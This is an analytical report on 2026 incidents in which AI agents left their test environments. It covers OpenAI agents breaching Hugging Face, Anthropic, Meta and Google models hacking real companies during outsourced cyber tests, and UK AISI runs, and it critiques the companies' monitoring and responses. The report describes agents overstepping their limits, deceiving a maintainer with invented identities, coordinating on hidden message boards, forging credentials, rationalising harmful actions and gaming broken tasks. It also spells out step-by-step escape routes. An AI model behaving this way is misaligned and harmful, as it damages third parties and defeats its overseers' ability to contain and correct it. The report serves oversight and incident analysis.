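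In October, Cathedral Systems, a security startup, announced that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, adds that Cathedral used an AI agent. It also reports that Anthropic said some of the activity had set off its monitoring before Cathedral came forward, and that it closed the access the same day.

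These were security firms that reported what they found, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have behaved differently. Still, RAND's levels rank attackers largely by their people, money and skill, and AI models reduce how much of each an attack requires, so defenses that would have stopped a small team in 2024 may not stop the same team now. Laboratories can use the models too, and in early November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defenses with the company's own models. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI also said it would more than quadruple its rewards for outsiders who report critical weaknesses.

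### Copied weights and temporary use

No public evidence shows that anyone copied model weights in these cases. The 2023 hacker reportedly got no further than the messaging system, and Ding took documents. In the other cases, the assurance that no weights were copied comes mainly from the companies, which know their systems best but would also lose the most by reporting otherwise. The Mythos group and the holders of the fraudulent accounts were able to use a model, while the other intruders got information, mostly about how laboratories work and what they are building.

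A developer that runs a model on its own service can cut off access to it. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the US government barred people who were not US nationals from using them. It restored access within three weeks. Such a developer can also keep a record of requests, so Anthropic may be able to check whether the Mythos group really stayed away from hacking. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic could neither cut off their use of the model nor record it. The stolen copy would remain as good at finding weaknesses in software as when it was taken, though it would gradually fall behind newer models. Anthropic has released three later versions of Mythos since April.

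Closing an account does not reverse what its user has already gained. If the three Chinese developers trained their models on 16 million of Claude's answers, those models keep the resulting abilities even after Anthropic has banned every account. This loss is smaller than a theft of weights, because distillation yields an imperfect imitation and the imitator still needs a model and computers of its own, but it is just as permanent. The loss of design details that an intruder has read in a forum is also permanent.

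Laboratories should therefore rely almost entirely on prevention to protect model weights, because discovering a theft quickly helps very little once someone has copied them. Quick discovery helps more when someone is only using a model, because the loss grows until somebody notices, and the Mythos group had access for at least two weeks.

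## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

No person picked the target of the July intrusion. For a week, Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was, and OpenAI did not know that the agent logs it held recorded a break-in.

OpenAI's August technical report is the fullest account. Hugging Face released its own timeline in late July, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. OpenAI could read what its agents had done and why, while Hugging Face worked from its platform's records and from logs it recovered from an outside computer the agents had taken over. Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's version. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings as OpenAI's adviser, but confirming the report was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work. All times below are in UTC.

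### Out of the test environment

On 5 July OpenAI took its package server offline because agents had seized control of it. It rebuilt the server, withdrew the credential that the agents shared, closed the paths they had used and limited the kinds of request they could make. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but just after midnight on 8 July agents got past these measures and reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project.

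These repairs failed to contain the agents because they fixed only the weaknesses that agents had already used. Agents with hacking skills still got their software from a server connected to the internet. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave messages for each other on the server and began asking there for material about their tests that was publicly hosted on Hugging Face.

On 9 July two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines that enclosed their sandboxes. OpenAI does not describe the weakness they used. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent instead went through the package server, whose traffic the controls allowed. The server had a zero-day, a flaw that its maker did not know about and had no fix for. This flaw made the server forward requests that had nothing to do with packages.

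It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for a flaw that nobody knew about. But a package server needs to contact only a few registries, and a rule limiting it to those addresses would have made it much less useful to an agent that had hijacked it. OpenAI has since begun restricting outbound connections from its research systems to a small set of approved destinations.

In OpenAI's first public account, from 21 July, the agents instead moved from machine to machine inside the research environment until they reached one with internet access. In the August report, the package server itself relayed their requests. This version fits Hugging Face's timeline and is probably more accurate. The July account may have mixed in details of the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems.

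### Into Hugging Face's servers

The agents next gained a base on the open internet. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using its service to run a public application that checked solutions to CyberGym, another set of hacking exercises. The application ran code submitted by strangers inside a container, a sealed-off space meant to limit what that code could do. On 9 July agents took full control of the container.

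OpenAI reports that the customer's application required no authentication, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, mentions a weak access key. OpenAI's own list of events also shows agents sharing a key for the application that morning. Either way, the protection was slight. The separation between Modal's customers held, and Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised.

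Agents also found a leaked login in a public archive of pasted text. It belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and the agents used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that should have been secret in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. They still worked because nobody had revoked them. The agent confirmed that they allowed changes to the owners' accounts, then posted them for other agents to use. Needing an account was a small obstacle anyway, since anyone can open one on Hugging Face, and a patient human intruder could have uploaded files under a false name.

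The barrier around the software that processes uploaded datasets was more important. This software opens files from strangers, so it has to treat every file as data, never as instructions, and run somewhere with nothing worth stealing. Hugging Face described this processing as the point where AI platforms are uniquely exposed.

Hugging Face handles datasets with processes called workers. Two flaws broke the separation between data and instructions. Early on 11 July, a file that an agent had uploaded caused a worker to return its internal settings, including credentials for live systems. That afternoon, the second flaw let agents run their own commands on a worker.

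Hugging Face might still have contained the intrusion if the workers had held no useful credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials from then on. Credentials taken from one system gave them access to stores of credentials for others. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one).

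One agent obtained a temporary credential that let it inspect the machine it was on, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for broader access. The company kept its code repositories behind a private network that only its own computers were supposed to join. The key for joining that network was among the secrets the agents had already copied, and they used it to enrol the hijacked container at Modal.

 

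Even a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack, according to unnamed people quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. But this compares one person with about 700 agents, so the agents' speed reflects their numbers as well as their skill.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI's report gives the extent at Hugging Face:

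- The agents ran code on 41 production workers and took full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and started a program with high privileges in another.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They collected credentials for the private network, several cloud services, production databases and the staff messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services.
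- They copied private data, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

"Administrator-equivalent" may overstate what the agents could do in the first cluster, because OpenAI elsewhere describes that access as read-only. Outside that cluster, they could make changes. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the software, which set off an automated process that ran their code. The proposal was closed without becoming part of any release. If it had been accepted, the intrusion could have spread to the platform's users.

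In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face mentioned internal datasets and several credentials but no source code. It was still assessing the damage. In a later timeline, the company added that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggest a connection with the hacking tests, and had read some operational data about search queries. It found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. Hugging Face's account is compatible with OpenAI's list, but neither company has published enough detail for an outsider to match the two.

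Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions, but these are only the ones it could recover, so the true number is probably higher. The company dates them from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* gives two and a half days, which fits only the period after the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems.

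Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. His account fits the lack of reported destruction, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials.

Other organizations were affected less. According to OpenAI, its agents used four accounts on other services, one as a relay and staging point, one for storage, and two only to read data. OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to those services.

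### The models involved

Agents running on an internal research model developed the main methods of entry and carried out the main chain of attacks. OpenAI describes the model as similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few employees used it.

GPT‑5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker by reproducing a method already used in the attack, and another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. This is good evidence that a model sold to the public, when run without its usual safeguards, can carry out such an attack once a method exists, but weaker evidence that GPT‑5.6 Sol would have found a method by itself.

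OpenAI argues that its products are much safer than these test versions. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. However, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompt its agents received. If instructions can change behaviour that much, readers need to see the prompt to judge how much the test's design contributed to the intrusion.

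OpenAI's description of the main model also changed. On 21 July the company called it a "pre-release model", which suggests a release was planned. A week later it said the model was a prototype never meant for release. The number of models is also uncertain. Business Standard's sources counted three, one of them misaligned and trained without some of the usual techniques, while OpenAI's report attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to two. The third may be a different internal model that took part in the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

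Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs. Much of the activity came through the same hijacked container, so Hugging Face would have had trouble telling the agents apart. Both companies describe the motive as stealing test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the files the intruder looked for, so the reasoning records are better evidence of it.

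### The separate attack on OpenAI's systems

The agents were also attacking OpenAI. OpenAI treats this as a separate compromise because it did not help the agents reach Hugging Face, although they used the same message board and the same account at Organization 1 in both attacks.

Beginning on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted piece of test software on the package server with a version they controlled. They were trying to get a practice machine to run it so that they could complete their task. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July the agents took over the server through another unknown flaw and stole the key it used to sign credentials, which let them forge administrator credentials.

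OpenAI could have made the forgeries useless by replacing that key, but it had not yet noticed the theft. On 19 July, agents running on the different internal model found the stolen material in a part of the server that anyone with access could read, and became administrators again.

The same day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to break out of a container and take control of the machine running it. Installing a fix would have closed that route. Other controls should have stopped them there, but some accounts used by programs had more permissions than they needed, as OpenAI acknowledged in the talk that Willison transcribed. The agents gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created network connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's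 internal systems to the internet.

OpenAI states that none of this affected customer data or how its products worked. The statement does not cover model weights or research code, but nothing in the report indicates that agents took either.

### How the companies connected the two cases

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security signals. The agents had spread through its clusters over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests its response had been too slow.

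Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read the 956 secrets, broke out of the container and created another administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the exercise it had been given. The alert therefore came before much of the damage at OpenAI, but people did not stop the agents in time.

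On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI gave its own monitoring more credit than the August report supports. It described the attack on Hugging Face's servers, then claimed that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, the alert concerned OpenAI's systems and did not indicate a link to Hugging Face. Forlini concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week.

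OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs. OpenAI now claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment when it already knew what to look for.

### Containment and shutdown

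Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI had more to undo because the agents had left ways to regain access. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access for the research environment's workloads and eventually removed the package server from that environment.

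Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July it told the public that the prototype was deactivated. The next day it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed.

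## Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake or by design

OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. In several other cases in 2026, the models did not need to exploit a flaw because their computers were already connected to the internet. In the tests that Irregular built, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers had deliberately turned the connection on.

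### The three cases that Anthropic found in July

In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment of the three incidents found in its July search. Its researchers reread the transcripts, restarted the models partway through them, and examined the models' internal activity. In all three cases, Claude was looking for a flag in a fictional company's systems, and its instructions did not limit where it could search.

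Irregular had given one fictional company a name that also belonged to a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in September that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

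Claude Mythos 5 created the malicious package. A document in the exercise told new employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 published its package under that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. To do so, it had to open accounts with real services, and at one point it tried to find money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems before the registry's security software removed it. One of those systems was the security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.

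According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had reasoned early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

The unreleased research model also failed to reach its intended target. It scanned outside addresses until it found a company's application with well-known weaknesses. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and had concluded that it was working on a complete replica. Later it noticed that the computer it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic thinks even this model went further than it should have.

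The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone following them live would have had time to step in. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It managed to reach two of the affected organizations in July, and neither had noticed anything.

### The case that the first search missed

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR's inquiry. The AI agents it used for its July search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of these, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary assessment is that this incident was no more severe than the others, and it has published little else about the case. The total is now four incidents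 in seven runs, all in tests by Irregular.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of an internet connection, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because it found all the known cases, it is much better evidence than the July search, but milder cases may remain, and Anthropic relied on its own model to recognize the serious ones.

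### One supplier and four laboratories

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also entered outside systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said it had also changed the company's internal systems.

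Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity testing in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target, and used credentials it had found in public online repositories to enter the other two. Google told reporters that Gemini had stopped by itself each time. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, the model retrieved no information from the systems.

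Adding up each laboratory's victims would probably count some of them twice. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that several customers' models attacked the same real domain because of the name clash. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model therefore probably broke into the same company, and Gemini may have too.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but they missed this little-known domain. That explains the name clash but not the other cases. Anthropic states that each of its July incidents involved a different scenario. Neither the package nor the scanning depended on a company's name, but both, like the name clash, depended on the open internet connection.

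Meta blames Irregular for the internet connection, while Anthropic refers to a misunderstanding between itself and the firm. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If this is right, "misconfiguration" is slightly misleading, because Irregular may have set up the environment much as it intended while its customers described a different one to their models. Irregular says that the access was unintentional, but it also argues that some tests need the internet because real attackers use it.

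The statements by Anthropic and Irregular are detailed enough to work out who was responsible for most of the controls in Anthropic's tests:

| Control | Responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the fictional target | Irregular | In one scenario it matched a real website |
| Network connection of the test machines | Irregular, on terms that both companies needed to agree | The connection was open, and neither company realized it |
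| Instructions about internet access and scope | Anthropic | They wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on the search |
| Classifiers and other product safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic left them off to measure the model's full ability |
| Checks before the test | Both | Neither company checked every route to the internet |
| Monitoring and review of records | Both | Neither company noticed the intrusions at the time |

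A laboratory therefore can't put all the blame on its supplier. Anthropic accepts this and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) took a similar position in a letter to Meta, in which it questioned the company's own containment and monitoring, and how the company authorizes tests with weaker safeguards.

Irregular says the attacks were hard to spot. It often has two or three days to run thousands of simulations, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs are also full of hacking that the models are supposed to do. These are good reasons for missing an attack in the logs, but testers can check whether a machine is connected to the internet before the first run. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called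 this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, and according to Semafor it has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. It has also promised more manual review and a white paper on safe testing. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that the firm gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrections, and offered no criteria for outsiders to verify them.

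### The UK institute's deliberate connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The testers left the internet open so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a real attacker. They also turned off the developers' classifiers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) had already pointed out that attackers usually have full internet access, so a test without it may not represent a realistic threat.

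Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of the actions. In the most serious sequence, one of them tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts and instructions in public for other agents, some of which found and used them.

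GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. According to OpenAI, it reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July through an alert about unusual data transfers, and its staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protects the institute's systems. Under the definitions used in this report, many of the 19 actions were near misses or misuse of services open to anyone, so the total should not be added to the number of break-ins in Irregular's tests. AISI also cautions that the actions were not 19 separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent.

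The internet was open in all 122 runs, so AISI can calculate how often models with a connection misused it. Anthropic's published figures do not allow this. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT‑5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 percent. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. This suggests a real difference between models, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the permitted limits. This may have encouraged them to go out of bounds, although agents in other runs did so when they had everything they needed.

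AISI's runs can't show how much a clear prohibition would have helped. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it gave no rules for using the internet, and AISI had no comparison group with such rules. The runs also can't show whether a model would break out of a closed environment, or how often it would behave like this in ordinary use, with classifiers on and no instruction to hack anything.

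It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that, according to AISI's technical report, Mythos 5 held back from more extensive hacking at some points. It may have seen some risk of real harm, but a model may also avoid certain actions in what it believes is an exercise.

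### Configuration error or bad judgement

Irregular argues that the name-clash case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily have broken in. The weak protection explains why the models were able to attack the site, but not why they did. In the vast majority of runs, models stayed inside the simulation.

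There is still a strong case for calling these incidents configuration errors. None of the break-ins during Irregular's tests could have happened in the same way if the internet connection had been closed. Models from four companies misbehaved in one supplier's tests, which also suggests a problem with the tests. Anthropic mostly took this view in July but revised it in September, saying it had put too much weight on what Claude claimed to believe. It now also blames its models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

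Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task made it less likely to do so.

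Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead far less often. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented much of the damage, so this case supports the configuration explanation more strongly than Mythos 5's behaviour does.

These incidents provide little evidence that newer models can be trusted to stop. The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging finding in July, when Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But the model continued its attack in most of the researchers' reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Mythos 5 was also newer than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic judged that it behaved worse.

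TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google did not class its case as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that the model believed the websites were part of the test. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did. But by the time it stopped, it had used guessed or found credentials to enter protected systems, and the claim that it stopped of its own accord rests on Google's word.

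The UK runs are further evidence that configuration is only part of the explanation. Mythos 5 deceived real people even though AISI had not told it that there was no internet, so a false statement about the network cannot be the reason. Because the model was still working on an exercise, it may have believed that these people were part of the scenario too.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of the runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do to a real company. Their rate is still too high to rely on their judgement alone.

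The configuration error gave the models internet access, and their judgement determined how they used it. Closing the connection is the best first remedy because it works even when a model reasons badly. It isn't an option for tests that need the internet or for agents that people use for work online, where safety depends on the model's judgement and on monitoring that can stop the model.

### What Anthropic changed in August

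Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Before resuming its internal tests, it installed a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal evaluations found several faulty configurations that models had used, but found no resulting break-ins outside the sandbox.

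Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests in a sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report any success.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
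- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope.

Confirming that a task is solvable addresses a common trigger. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet when they had trouble reaching their targets, and some of AISI's prompts made a solvable task look impossible. The rule about prompts also requires testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection. If a model is wrongly told it has no access and then finds a connection, it has some reason to doubt that what it reaches is real. The August post does not explain how Anthropic will check that its partners follow these practices.

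Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built and installed a similar classifier for them. The company suspects that training tasks that reward cheating teach models to cross boundaries. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result makes the suspicion plausible, but in September Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5.

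Anthropic later tested its protections against the three July incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning.

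## Why unauthorized access happened again after warnings

Anthropic found its four cases only when it reviewed old records. OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, and some staff saw them at the time. OpenAI's technical report dates these signs closely enough for readers to follow what staff knew and decided.

### The warnings before July

On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to create a task the agent could not do as written. After a long search for another way, the agent tried to reach the files through the shared package server. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

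Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential for downloading software, and that credential was enough to read and leave notes. OpenAI does not report that any of its staff noticed at this stage.

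On 26 May agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server, relying partly on what they had read in the notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no decision that followed, and the activity continued through June. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, claims that the team decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell its superiors. That goes further than OpenAI's account, which says only that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board. The team may have recognized the danger and not reported it, or it may have thought the notes were just a curiosity.

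The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. Agents had taken administrator rights on the package server the day before. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Because the evaluation was a hacking test, the staff may have thought the scanning and break-ins were part of it.

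Late on 4 July the server failed under the agents' activity. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorized administrator account and took the server offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had come across it again on 27 June. OpenAI repaired the server, and the rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the server's maker and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next afternoon, the agents had internet access and a new message board.

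US congressman Casar writes in *OpenAI follow up letter* that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after each of these three warnings. That is fair for May and June, but in July OpenAI interrupted them for two or three days. A group of state attorneys general list two more warning signs in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). One agent reportedly left instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring had reportedly been disconnected in some earlier tests. Casar complains that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the claim about monitoring.

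### The September cases

After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI was training again by 20 September, and another agent escaped.

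Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of this agent, which had to use biographical clues to identify who wrote a blog post. OpenAI meant it to work from a stored copy of the web, but the search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent guessed which published test the task came from and looked through that test's questions for the answer. When this failed too, it began testing its network access. OpenAI's controls blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent reached it through a gap in the filter on the domain name system, the service that turns web names into numerical addresses. It tried the chatbot out with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

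OpenAI's monitoring flagged the run within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically. When it didn't, staff were unsure whether it was supposed to, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had announced that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert was classed as less severe, or staff did not follow the rule. The automatic stop was also very new. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools* (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI was still telling members of Congress that its engineers were developing automated shutdown.

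OpenAI responded by pausing all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and had used data from the Census Bureau, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. One agent had found a login exposed online and used it to get Census data. OpenAI conceded that the agent should not have done so but said the data were not sensitive, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*.

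A paper by outside researchers, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), also describes failed attempts to hack a site of the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several departments and five states. The researchers could not link all of this to OpenAI, and they found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. The failed hacks were near misses and much of the rest was misuse of open sites, but the use of the Census login was probably unauthorized access.

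Only the 20 September event is certainly a repeat. Boston 25 News reports when the visits to government sites were disclosed but not when they happened, and they may have happened before July.

### Persistence and tasks with no honest solution

Unauthorized access may have happened again because training rewards persistence, credentials and services are shared, fixes close only one route at a time, or warnings never reach anyone able to stop the work. These causes need different remedies, so it matters which ones apply in each case.

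If an agent completes a broken task by improper means, reinforcement learning strengthens that behavior. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more rights than it needed, took control of the machine, changed the time stamp and received a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a similar case in which an agent copied a program that it was supposed to recreate. Probing of this kind became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind the July intrusion.

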